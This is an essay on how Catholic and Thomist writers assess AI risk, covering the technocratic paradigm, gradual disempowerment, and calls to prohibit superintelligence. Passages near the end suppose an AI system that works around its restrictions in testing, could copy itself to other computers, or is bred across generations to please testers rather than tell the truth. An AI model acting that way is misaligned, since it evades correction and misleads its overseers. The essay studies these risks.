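Thomas B. Fowler, an engineer who has written about AI for CatholicCulture.org, argues in *AI, its capabilities and threats* (2024) that AI can never "take control" because it does not perceive reality. He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long predicted that advanced AI will kill everyone. Fowler's example is a self-driving car, which detects shapes and movements and follows its program but never perceives the shapes as real people. He blames David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that all our ideas are copies of sense impressions. Fowler thinks engineers have built this mistaken theory of knowledge into their machines and that more computing power cannot remove it. Thomists also reject Hume's theory, but Fowler's argument does not depend on Aquinas's claim that the intellect has no bodily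 organ.

Fowler points to chatbot failures in 2023 and 2024, when Google's search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks, and a lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented. He also calculates that a supercomputer is 29 trillion times faster than a 1950s mainframe, and says it is still nowhere near sentient. First Things' *AI Doesn’t Know What It’s Doing*, an essay that makes the same case in much the same words, adds a comparison with the early telescope makers. They saw their instruments improve with every advance in glass and lens grinding, and did not know that diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through an opening, would limit any telescope, even one with perfect lenses.

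Fowler (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists things he believes machines will never do, including creative problem-solving and formulating new scientific theories and mathematical theorems. He says AI would have to do these things to threaten anything beyond certain types of jobs. At least one item on the list was out of date within two years, because AI systems proved several long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. Fowler could answer that the machines found those proofs by following an algorithm, without creativity. That would mean a machine can produce a new theorem without creativity, and it may not need creativity for the other things on his list either.

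The weak point is the assumption that a machine needs understanding to do whatever we need understanding to do. This assumption does not come from Aquinas's theory, and neither Feser's essay nor Augros's lectures depend on it. Feser expects better simulations. Augros says in *No, AI Doesn’t Have a Soul*, a National Catholic Register interview about the lectures, that AI generates "what for us would be effects of understanding", such as speech and musical compositions. He compares it to a thesaurus, which contains more words than he knows but understands none of them.

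People who take reassurance from machines' failures have had to find new failures as machines improved. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2019) discussed a kind of language puzzle named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick", a reader knows at once that "it" means the tree, but computers at the time found such sentences very difficult. The post paraphrased a joke by another computer scientist, Oren Etzioni, who asked how machines could take over the world if they couldn't work out what "it" refers to. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely. A Thomist can still say that chatbots don't understand them, but the failure Etzioni joked about is no longer a reason to feel safe.

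Other writers think AI is dangerous because it is incompetent. In 2019 Feser reviewed *The AI Delusion*, a book by the economist Gary Smith, for City Journal, an American policy magazine. He wrote that the book shows the real danger is that machines "will always remain infinitely dumber" than we are. Smith was mainly concerned with data mining, in which computers search huge amounts of data for patterns. In enough data, the temperature in an obscure Australian town will seem to track the American stock market. A person can see that the two are unrelated, but a computer has no concept of weather or shares. When the coincidence is more plausible, such as an apparent link between a medical treatment and recovery, researchers may trust it because a powerful computer found it. Mind Matters' *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous* (2019) similarly locates the danger in the fact that "we think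 computers are smarter than us".

This is a good argument, but it does not make misuse the only danger. In Smith's cases nobody intends any harm. Feser opens his review by allowing that AI "may prove more dangerous as it advances", so he does not seem to treat its incompetence as a safeguard. The First Things essay says that people will give AI systems too much responsibility "not from malicious intent, but through overconfidence", yet it later describes the resulting danger as "misuse". If misuse includes honest mistakes about what a machine can do, nearly every AI disaster will involve misuse.

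Fowler develops the point about trust further than the others. In *The Real Dangers of AI*, a chapter of his 2025 book, he writes that predictions of catastrophe, from massive job losses to extinction, "can safely be dismissed", and adds in passing that people can pull the plug at any time. Yet he then describes how AI could cause a catastrophe. If a power grid or a missile-launch system depends on AI, a programming bug, an unforeseen situation, an intruder, or an unexpected interaction among its parts could be disastrous. He recommends keeping humans involved who can supply the connection with reality that the machine lacks.

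Fowler dismisses the scenario in which a machine seizes control, but his 2024 summary describes a dilemma in which society has become so complex that it needs AI-type systems to sustain itself. If so, shutting one of them down may mean turning off the electricity. His account therefore leads towards passive loss of control, which does not require the machines to have any intelligence. *The Artificial God* (Catholic World Report, 2025) makes a similar reply to people who find the mediocrity of chatbots reassuring. It mentions automated telephone lines and banks, and argues that there is no comfort in "the surrender of human agency to something dumber than us".

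### Blaming the machine

The argument about blame is the least speculative of the four, because it doesn't depend on a forecast of what machines will be able to do. In Thomist ethics, people deserve praise or blame for what they do knowingly and willingly. A machine neither knows nor wills, so it cannot deserve blame, and any blame for the harm it does must belong to humans. When a bank tells a customer that the algorithm refused the loan, it leaves out the people responsible, the managers who bought the system and decided to rely on it.

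Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, objects to this kind of evasion. In Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes that technologists must not "hide behind" the complexity of systems whose workings nobody can inspect. In his interview with the National Catholic Register, Augros cites C.S. Lewis's argument in *The Abolition of Man* that what we call humanity's power over nature is really some people's power over others. Augros thinks this is certainly true of large technology companies. People who talk only about what AI will do to humanity may overlook who owns it.

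Some fears about AI deserve this criticism. A company that warns about its product's future powers can make itself look important while distracting people from the harm the product already does. And if the public comes to think of AI systems as independent agents, a court may find it harder to hold anyone accountable.

The argument about blame shows who is responsible for a system, but not whether they can stop it. To conclude that people will keep control, one would have to assume that whoever is responsible for a machine can also control it. That assumption is sometimes false. The owners of a dam, for example, are responsible when it bursts, but they cannot then hold back the water.

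Benanti accepts the argument about blame and also fears losing control of AI. He calls building "uncontrollable systems" morally unacceptable and says superintelligence must not be developed without sufficient oversight. The two positions support each other. Because a machine cannot share the blame, its makers cannot excuse themselves by saying it acted on its own. They must answer for releasing a system they cannot bring back under control, so they have more reason to check beforehand whether they can control it.

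People can also avoid blame by calling AI an instrument. A manufacturer who says that AI is just a tool, and that everything depends on how people use it, shifts responsibility to the customer. This excuse assumes that tools are neutral. According to Vatican Observatory's *Artificial intelligence friend or foe*, the Dominican philosopher Anselm Ramelow said in a talk that it is a trap to think of a knife as something neutral that one can use for good or evil. He argued that every tool reflects a person's desire to create in imitation of God, and so has some good in it from the start. Ramelow was defending the worth of what people make, but if a tool carries something of its maker's purpose, the maker bears some responsibility for it before anyone uses it.

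### Who dismisses the fear and who ranks it lower

Costa and Fowler clearly think the fear of an AI takeover is unfounded, and so does the First Things essay, which says that AI will never "take over". Costa argues from the nature of intellect and will, and is mostly answering film-makers. He mentions that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk have allegedly made similar claims, but says he has never checked. Fowler relies on the limits of the technology, so events could refute his conclusion in a way that they could not refute Costa's.

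Syro-Malabar LA's *A Tale of Talents*, an article on a Catholic church website, states the inference most briefly. It calls AI an intelligent tool that works only within what its programmers have conceived, and continues, "As such, AI cannot be seen as a threat to humanity." The article cites Fowler but omits Fowler's list of possible catastrophes.

Augros, who denies AI an intellect and a will as firmly as Costa does, names three dangers in his interview. People may use AI for bad purposes, AI itself may start "getting out of control and really causing problems", and society may forget the difference between a machine and a human being. Following Lewis, he fears the control of some people by others more than a takeover by technology, but he still considers loss of control a danger.

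Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026) also ranks the dangers without dismissing any. It warns less about an "AI invasion" than about people's inhumanity to one another, especially in modern bureaucracies. It traces that inhumanity to Adam and Eve, whose choice has taken new forms with every advance in technology. It rejects the idea that nobody can stop AI, and supposes that we could restrict it as we could nuclear bombs. This ranking comes from the doctrine of original sin and would make sense to a Christian who had never heard of Aquinas's theory of the intellect. Paragraph 102 of the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* also puts malicious users first, but the reasons it gives are timing and the historical record.

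Denying that AI can understand settles little about what it will be able to do in the future. Another essay in Catholic World Report, *What place does AI have in ministry or the lay apostolate?*, describes AI as a sophisticated tool that will never understand, intend or care about anything. It leaves most abuses to legislation and international treaties, but admits that it is "impossible to predict" how much generative AI will eventually be able to do. The theologian Charles Camosy (2023) calls some fears about AI legitimate and others "fairy tales" from the cinema.

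Several academic Thomists who have lectured on AI have concentrated on how it affects its users. In a talk in Rome, Pakaluk argued that when Socrates showed people they had contradicted themselves on a serious matter, they could feel ashamed and change their lives, whereas a chatbot will affirm a contradiction if its user asks for one. Pakaluk fears that AI will leave people more comfortable among the shadows in Plato's cave because it will not truly refute them. A summary of Ramelow's lecture *AI and Ethics* (2025), given at the Dominican House of Studies in Washington, lists risks to dignity, personal relationships, moral growth and authenticity.

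James Brent, another Dominican, told a conference in 2025 that people need an account of what a person is before they can say what is good or bad for one. He recommended the account that Karol Wojtyła, the philosopher who became Pope John Paul II, built on Aquinas, in which self-governance is one of six properties of a person. The Gibbons Institute's *The Future of Personhood and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the conference, applies the idea of self-governance to students who let ChatGPT write their essays, drivers who let a car drive itself and judges who base their decisions solely on AI output. Each slowly loses a skill, and with it some of the power to govern themselves.

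## The view that technology comes to rule its makers

Catholic writers worried about losing control of technology before anyone had built an electronic computer. They thought people would arrange their lives around their tools until they could no longer do without the tools or judge what the tools were for. They did not imagine machines with minds. Pope Francis, drawing heavily on the priest and philosopher Romano Guardini (1885–1968), called the outlook behind this the technocratic paradigm. Leo XIV has since applied the idea to AI.

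### Guardini on power that nobody answers for

In the 1920s Guardini wrote letters from Lake Como about what industry was doing to an older way of life. In the ninth letter, which *Man and Technique* reproduces in part, he describes the new technology as destructive "because it is not under human control". He argued that human beings had made a habitable world out of a nature that threatened them on all sides, but in doing so had released new forces that now threatened them. Guardini did not want to go back. He believed that Christianity had made modern science possible, and he asked for more technology, as long as it was "more human".

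In his 1951 book on power, Guardini offered an explanation of how people can lose control of forces that consist entirely of human activity. In a passage that *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini* quotes, he imagines someone asking "who did this?" and finding no person or community that can reply "I" or "we". The exercise of power then begins to resemble a natural phenomenon. He still thought that some person is always responsible for a use of power, if only for permitting it, even when affairs are so disordered that nobody can hold that person to account.

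Guardini's argument does not depend on Aquinas's theory of the intellect, and someone who believed that machines think could accept it as it stands. Guardini wrote both of his academic theses on Bonaventure, a Franciscan contemporary of Aquinas.

### How a convenience becomes something nobody can refuse

Francis (2015) devoted much of the third chapter of *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, to this process. Michael Hanby, a philosopher at the Catholic University of America, calls the chapter "a real magisterial development" of what the two previous popes had taught. Francis's account can be read as having four steps, though he does not number them. A parole board can illustrate them, because the International Theological Commission mentions software that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend.

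First, people come to judge their work by its efficiency. Francis traces this to a habit of treating the world as shapeless material to control, which has spread from the laboratory to the rest of life. The parole board, which used to ask whether a prisoner had changed, now gets a risk score from a program within seconds and starts to rate its own work by how many cases it clears.

Institutions then adapt to the tool. The board shortens its hearings and employs fewer caseworkers, and prison staff record whatever the program counts. Francis writes that technological products "are not neutral", because they create a framework that conditions how people live. He adds that choices that look purely instrumental are really choices about what kind of society to have.

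In the third step, people lose the habit of judging. After ten years most of the board's members have never decided a case without a score. Francis blames specialisation, which makes it hard to see how things fit together. Guardini described such people more harshly. According to The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*, his "Mass Man" is content to let his own machines' standards shape him.

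Finally, nobody can refuse. A member who distrusts the score may still overrule it, but has no case notes to rely on and little experience, and will take the blame if the prisoner reoffends. Hanby makes the same point about smartphones in *The Artificial God*, his essay for Catholic World Report. Anyone may decline to own one and accept considerable disadvantages, but nobody can avoid having to choose. He thinks that soon, when everyone who remembers life without smartphones has died, people will no longer see that there was a choice.

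The program may work exactly as its designers intended. Nobody has misused it in the sense of directing it to a bad end, and it has not resisted anyone. The board has nevertheless lost control of its own decisions. This is a small case of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, and a counterexample to the claim that the danger lies only in bad users.

Francis sometimes makes the process sound inevitable. In paragraph 108 he says it is now "inconceivable" to use technology as a mere instrument. Yet in paragraph 112 he says that people are free to limit and direct it, as some cooperatives of small producers do when they choose less polluting methods. The statements are compatible if the first describes whole societies and the second describes exceptions. But Francis says little about what made the exceptions possible. The parole board could, for instance, decide one case in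 ten without seeing the score, so that its members keep their skill and can check the program against their own judgement.

### Three reasons for saying that a tool is not neutral

Someone who regards AI as a neutral instrument will say that the board should have used it better. Hanby calls this the "Boromir paradigm", after the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who wants good people to use the enemy's ring. He replies that people usually acquire a technology first and find out what it is for afterwards. Nobody knew twenty years ago that they needed an iPhone, so good purposes could not have guided its adoption.

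In the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, under the heading "The technocratic paradigm and digital power", Leo XIV (2026) takes up Francis's phrase before he turns to AI itself. He writes that technology "is not simply a tool" and that people must keep AI from "dominating humanity". A Thomist can take the second phrase to mean that AI could dominate people as a debt or a drug can, without wanting to, although the phrase may sound like the science fiction that Costa mocks.

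Leo and Francis give somewhat different reasons for denying that technology is neutral. CommBox's *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026) quotes Leo as saying that technology takes on the characteristics of those who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it". If that were the only reason, better people would solve the problem by making better technology. Francis also attributes an "internal logic" to technology, which affects even those who mean well. The International Theological Commission gives a third reason with its example of motorways, which rearrange people's lives whatever the character of the engineers.

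The commission also says that in the digital age the idea of the universal refers less to a common nature and more to what people share through global connections. This should trouble a Thomist more than the motorways do, because for Aquinas grasping common natures is what an intellect does. The commission is therefore describing people who make less use of the one power that, on the Thomist view, machines can never have.

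Hanby develops this worry. He quotes Aquinas's derivation of the word "intellect" from reading what is inside a thing, and argues that AI separates "intelligence" from any such reading. He warns that people who let a machine attend, remember and reason for them will soon be unable to do these things themselves, and will not know what they are missing. Hanby denies AI understanding as firmly as Feser does, but he thinks this makes the danger worse, because people would be deferring to something with no grasp of truth.

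### Disempowerment without a revolt

In January 2025, the month the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a group made up mostly of AI researchers described a similar danger in terms of economics and political science. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no system ever schemed against anyone.

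They first ask why these institutions serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think the larger part is that institutions need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Firms have to pay workers, who spend the money, so the economy largely produces what they want. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers. Even a destructive ideology has needed enough surviving people to spread it.

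If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence ends. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens because they hardly need to tax them. A firm or country that kept close human oversight of its AI would fall behind competitors that did not. People might remain rich while losing their influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In the worst case, which it calls absolute disempowerment, people could no longer afford to live because AI-run industries would outbid them for land and energy.

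Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, having institutions check one another, may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, for example, citizens will depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Their account has since appeared in the technical literature on AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate pathway that is unintended, involves many agents, and has no single defining event.

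In the accounts of both Francis and Kulveit's group, people adopt a technology for sensible reasons, those who hold out suffer for it, and everything may seem to be going well. Both also have doubts about giving people money in place of work. Francis says that financial help for the poor must always be provisional because work is "part of the meaning of life on this earth", while Kulveit and colleagues think work matters because it gives people leverage.

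They differ more deeply over what there is to lose. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned if it gives people what they want, and they leave aside whether it is just. Francis and Hanby worry about the wants themselves. On the first view, a population content to let machines do its thinking might count as well served, at least while it kept its influence, but Hanby would say it had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues partly recognise this problem, noting that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them.

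The research also helps Guardini's admirers explain why, if technology had already escaped human control in the 1920s, the following century brought longer lives and, in many countries, the vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that factories, offices and armies still needed people, and so had to keep them healthy and give them some reason to cooperate. On that reading, Guardini saw a real tendency at a time when the need for people still held it back and was not yet under threat.

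This part of the argument depends on AI that can compete with people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The Catholic version assumes much less. Hanby thinks mediocre AI might be more dangerous, and a parole board can stop using its own judgement when it relies on quite a simple program.

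### Whether an elite would rule, or the machines, or nobody

Francis gives two answers in consecutive paragraphs. In paragraph 107 he says technology shapes society to suit "certain powerful groups", having earlier called it extremely risky for a small part of humanity to hold so much power. In paragraph 108 he says technology's own logic dominates the people who use it, presumably including those groups. At the Vatican launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) emphasized power between people, saying the letter calls for turning "dominating modes of power into forms of shared power".

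Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on a small group of humans gaining power. They suggest that power might instead pass to AI systems at the expense of all humans, since the systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Some systems might, in effect, own themselves. Owning the machines would not necessarily protect the owners, either. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Guardini had a similar doubt about elites. As National Catholic Register's *Romano Guardini Diagnosed the Pride of Our Age* summarises him, technology has given them great power, but they often cannot control the outcome.

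A Thomist will object that a system without a will cannot rule anyone. That seems right if ruling means giving commands for a purpose one understands. But it does not follow that humans rule, because it may be that nobody does. Guardini's comparison with a natural phenomenon describes that case well.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the owners of AI all became saints. If the harm would then stop, the owners were in control. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think it would continue, because a scrupulous firm that kept people in charge would lose to a less scrupulous one. Leo appeals to people to build "for the common good", but under such competition a company that did so could go bankrupt unless governments bound its competitors to the same rules.

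A machine's lack of a will matters most when the state uses it. After the Second World War Guardini warned an audience of students about "the unity of inhumanity and machine", which Plough's *Will There Be an AI Apocalypse?* explains as the authority of the state joining with the power of technology. Kulveit and colleagues observe that police and soldiers can refuse orders, which has always limited what a government can do to its people. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd because he understands what he has been told to do and can will otherwise. If Thomists are right, no machine can refuse in that sense, though it might malfunction. The danger here is the machine's obedience, because everyone except those who give the orders loses control.

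### Whether anyone asks if a given system can be stopped

An engineer may find this critique of modern culture beside the point. Suppose a company is about to release a system that worked around its restrictions during testing. Someone needs to find out whether the operators would notice if it did so again, whether they could shut it down, and whether it could copy itself to other computers. The critique doesn't answer these questions, and it can make them seem shallow. InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026) lists among the encyclical's key ideas that "the main problem is not the machine, but the technocratic paradigm". Catholic Outlook's *Almost a Blasphemy* (2026) reads the International Theological Commission as saying that the danger is not that AI might replace humanity but that people might be persuaded it can or should. A Catholic who learned about AI from these two articles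 would have little reason to ask whether operators could shut a system down.

In *Laudato Si'*, Francis notes that there is no conclusive proof that genetically modified cereals harm people, then turns to their social effects. He says that land passes to a few owners, small farmers disappear, and infertile seeds would tie the remaining farmers to large suppliers. That order is reasonable if the grain is safe to eat. But nobody has settled whether AI is safe, so a writer who moves straight on to its ownership leaves out the more urgent question. Francis does ask for independent research on the crops. He also does not dismiss technical remedies, but objects to seeking "only" a technical one.

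Defenders of the Catholic approach can reply that the race between companies, and the concentration of power in a few of them, make unsafe systems likely. A developer that spends six extra months on testing may lose its customers to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies have an incentive to resist regulation, and that the richer they become, the more they can spend on resisting it. The International Theological Commission complains about both the race towards AGI and algorithms that no public authority has seen. On this view, someone who asks only whether a particular system can be stopped overlooks the incentives its makers had to put off finding out.

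Enrico Beltramini (2021), in *The Government of Evil Machines*, takes this reply to its extreme. He applies Guardini to the risk that AI could destroy humanity, and argues that ethical rules for programmers or machines will fail in a culture that pursues technological power for its own sake. Programmers may make a system safe, but nobody can prevent someone else from removing the safeguards. His "intelligent machines" are sentient and free to ignore their instructions, which a Thomist thinks impossible, but the point about safeguards depends only on what humans do. His conclusion is too strong, though, because many countries ban reproductive human cloning, and the bans have held so far in the same technological culture.

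The reply is persuasive about the race but less so about concentration. A single company without rivals would have no one to race, and inspectors can watch three laboratories more easily than three hundred. Breaking up the largest firms might spread power more fairly, but it might also increase the number of places from which a dangerous system could escape. Catholic writers who condemn both the race and the monopoly need to say what they would do when reducing one makes the other worse.

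Explaining why companies build unsafe systems also does not help anyone recognise one. That requires engineering tests, including tests for the sudden loss of control of a single system. But once an economy relies on a system, a working off switch may be of little use, because shutting the system down would do too much damage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to detect this dependence early, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the amount those systems spend without supervision. *Laudato Si'* proposes no such measures in its chapter on technology, although a pope who thinks people are gradually surrendering their judgement has good reason to want them.

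## Catholic theologians and ethicists who take loss of control and extinction seriously

Some Catholic theologians and ethicists ask whether people could stop a powerful AI system, and a few write about human extinction. The most prominent deny that machines have wisdom or real agency, but this does not reassure them. They are less clear about exactly what they fear. Some of their warnings are about a machine escaping its operators' control and others are about people handing their decisions over to it, and sometimes both appear in the same sentence.

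### Paolo Benanti

Benanti lectured at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome until 2025 and is a Vatican consultant on AI, according to the Berkley Center's *Paolo Benanti*. In his 2026 article for Transformer, he writes that human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty, which Christians regard as qualities of the soul. However well an algorithm imitates them, he writes, it "cannot possess the breath of life". He adds that a computer "likely" could not produce subjective experience by running a program, however complex. A strict Thomist would drop the "likely", because Thomists intend the argument from matter as a proof.

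None of this limits what a machine can do. Benanti describes superintelligence as technology designed to "surpass the faculties that define our species", and he allows that a system might meet the functional benchmarks for AGI and still have no inner life. He worries that if the companies succeed, people may find themselves obeying something that outperforms them but has no wisdom, which he calls "the inadvertent erection of a new, lifeless authority". He thinks a machine, unlike a human tyrant, cannot have a change of heart, so its lack of wisdom makes the loss of control worse.

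He puts the burden of proof on the builders, who may not develop superintelligence until there is a "broad, verified scientific consensus" that they can do it safely and controllably, and clear public consent. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, so nobody has yet met the first condition. A Catholic who adopts this rule can oppose building superintelligence because experts have not agreed that it is safe, without having to predict a catastrophe or know how one would come about.

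Benanti doesn't describe how a system would become uncontrollable. He condemns building "uncontrollable systems" and "over-delegating our critical decisions to them" in a single sentence, though the two call for different precautions. A hospital can stop over-delegating by returning those decisions to its doctors, but that wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself to computers outside the hospital.

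One commenter on the article agreed with its spirit but disliked the talk of a divine spark. Even if humans have souls and machines don't, the commenter wrote, we don't know what souls do, so we can infer little from the difference about what AI could become capable of. The commenter feared that other people would use the difference to set a limit on AI's capabilities, though Benanti himself does not.

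### The appeal to Leo XIV and the Statement on Superintelligence

Benanti's condemnation of uncontrollable systems first appeared in a document he wrote with computer scientists. In September 2025 a group of experts addressed an appeal, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, to Leo XIV, political leaders and "all People of Good Will". The group declared that "building uncontrollable systems or over-delegating decisions is morally unacceptable", and that the law must prohibit it. A copy titled *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) lists eighteen drafters. Benanti was the scientific coordinator and the only Catholic cleric. The others included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, scientists who have all warned that AI could cause human extinction, as well as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the musician will.i.am.

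In 2026 Benanti repeated the sentence almost word for word and put it in a religious context. The drafters had described human intelligence as a capacity for wisdom, moral reasoning and orientation towards truth and beauty, and Benanti added that these belong to the soul. His co-drafters had reached the same conclusion about uncontrollable systems without appealing to the soul. Benanti uses the soul to explain why human beings should stay in charge, but the case for a prohibition depends on whether anyone can control the systems.

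The Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". The September appeal set the same two conditions. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Because this definition concerns performance, a Thomist can sign the statement without conceding that such a machine would understand anything.

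Benanti is the only Catholic cleric Hardin names among the signatories. The announcement also names two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, who address the machines themselves more directly than he does. Moore objects to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Kim to "machines and mechanisms we cannot control".

Jewish and Christian leaders issued a different statement in Rome the same month. Its signatories included Ryan Anderson and Carter Snead of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, according to the center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). The leaders said that AI should remain "secure, safe, ethical, and under responsible human control", according to a summary of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025). This is a much weaker demand than a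 prohibition, and someone who feared only careless or wicked operators could agree to it.

The Future of Life Institute has ties to several people who have brought these fears into Catholic discussion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the institute is a donor to the publisher of the outlet that carried Benanti's article. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green belongs to the institute's community of AI safety researchers, and William Jones, who wants the Church to help create a taboo on superintelligence, works for it. These ties don't weaken their arguments, but a Catholic sceptic may fairly ask how much of the concern came from Catholic thought and how much from outside. In Green's case, much of it came from papal texts.

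### Brian Patrick Green

Green leads the work on technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk* (Green, 2015) starts from paragraph 79 of *Laudato Si'*, where Francis quotes Benedict XVI's statement that the Church "must above all protect mankind from self-destruction". Green concludes that the Church is "now officially in the business of protecting humankind from extinction" and counts AI among the threats.

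Green relies heavily on one sentence from Francis, who was writing about care for nature and does not mention AI in the passage. Still, a duty to prevent self-destruction doesn't obviously depend on the means, and the environmental setting helps Green because environmental harm can be unintended. Francis also quotes Paul VI, who warned in 1971 that humanity might ruin nature by exploiting it thoughtlessly and become "a victim of this degradation". People who burned coal, for example, did not intend to flood coastlines. If self-destruction includes harm of that kind, the Church's duty extends well beyond preventing misuse. The same point appears in a Santa Clara Magazine essay on existential risk, in a discussion of fossil fuels and nuclear energy, both of which people developed for good purposes: "Becoming collectively so dangerous was never any one person's intent."

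Green (2024), in *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, adds an argument from Aquinas, who bases the precepts of natural law on human inclinations. Like all things, people are inclined to preserve themselves, and like other animals, to have and raise children. Because they have reason, they are also inclined to seek the truth and live in society. Green turns these inclinations into five values: survival, sustainability, sociality, education and truth-seeking. He argues that nobody can consistently deny them, because reasoning requires living people, a society and some concern for truth.

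This shows that a person must be alive now to reason, but not that they must care about the distant future. Someone could reason perfectly well without caring whether anyone is alive in the year 3000. Green's theology partly fills this gap. He thinks that loving one's neighbour includes doing what is necessary to maintain life on Earth, and he ends with the command in Deuteronomy to choose life "so that we and our children may live". The philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) also treats extinction as a Thomist question in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, and lists AI among its possible causes, with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids.

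In 2024, Green said that some people want to slow AI down and others want to speed it up, that both groups think their approach will do more for human survival, and that it is unclear who is right. But he read the sentence about self-destruction as "a firm stance in favor of caution".

Green was more specific by June 2026, when he responded to a call from the AI company Anthropic for "a meaningful slowdown or pause" in advanced AI development. Anthropic had warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Gina Christian's article *Catholic expert commends Anthropic for global call to slow down AI* quotes Green's response. He feared a "values lock-in", in which the first system's values, whatever they are, pass to every later version because the machine is in charge of making them. He said the process could "spiral out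 of control" and people might no longer be able to control the machine's behaviour.

Suppose engineers score a system partly on how pleased its testers are, and the system uses that score to choose among designs for its successor. Each generation may get better at pleasing testers without getting better at telling them the truth. After ten generations, perhaps no human understands the design well enough to correct it. Green speaks of the machine "choosing its values", which a Thomist would say it cannot do. But the same thing can happen without any such choice, as long as nobody re-examines the score. Green is describing a machine that escapes human control, whether or not it understands anything.

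Green also takes catastrophe literally and proposes ways to prepare for it. In *Emerging technologies, catastrophic risks, and ethics*, Green (2016) recommends confining research on risky technologies to professionals, steering development towards good uses, and preparing to recover from disasters. His statement of research interests in the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Green* includes refuges "both on and off of the Earth". These measures suit some dangers better than others. Confining research to professionals keeps a dangerous technology away from terrorists, but well-meaning professionals can still lose control of it. A refuge might protect people from a plague, but perhaps not from an AI system capable of finding it.

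Green raised several other concerns before loss of control when he discussed Leo's encyclical on a panel in 2026. When a bishop asks in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI* what lawmakers should do, Green begins with the protection of children, deepfakes, education and international relations, and then mentions nuclear security. Later he says that some people call AI "the final exam", in which humanity must learn to be ethical "and not destroy ourselves". Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches theology at the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome, was also on the panel and worried that people would outsource to AI what makes them most human, from writing a paper to deciding on a lethal attack.

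The last question was about a proposal for the United States and China to postpone superintelligence until 2040. With little time left, the moderator gave it to the third panellist, Erin Dumbacher, an expert on nuclear weapons. She replied that people in the field disagree about whether superintelligence is attainable. Neither of the Catholic ethicists had a chance to answer.

### The Vatican's research group

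Green also belongs to a group of North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists invited to study AI by the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, part of the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Paul Scherz, a moral theologian who has written elsewhere on risk and prudence, was a lead author of the group's two books, and Green was a lead author of the second. The Dominican Anselm Ramelow contributed to both. The chapters are unsigned, so Scherz and the other contributors share responsibility for them. The books are scholarship, not Church teaching.

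The introduction to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, mostly uses "existential" in its older philosophical sense. Its "existential questions" are about what intelligence, personhood and consciousness are, and the group thinks such questions often underlie "dystopian fears of a world ruled by AI". The group contrasts the all-capable AI of "our sci-fi imaginations" with systems that already raise ethical problems, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

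A few pages later the group defines AGI and superintelligence. It says that these concepts are central for people who "frame the promises and perils of AI in existential terms", but that the distinction between general and narrow AI is perhaps more useful because it helps people manage their expectations. The introduction takes its definition of AGI from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but doesn't take up the problem of control. The group had substantially finished writing in June 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI systems looked much further from AGI than they do now.

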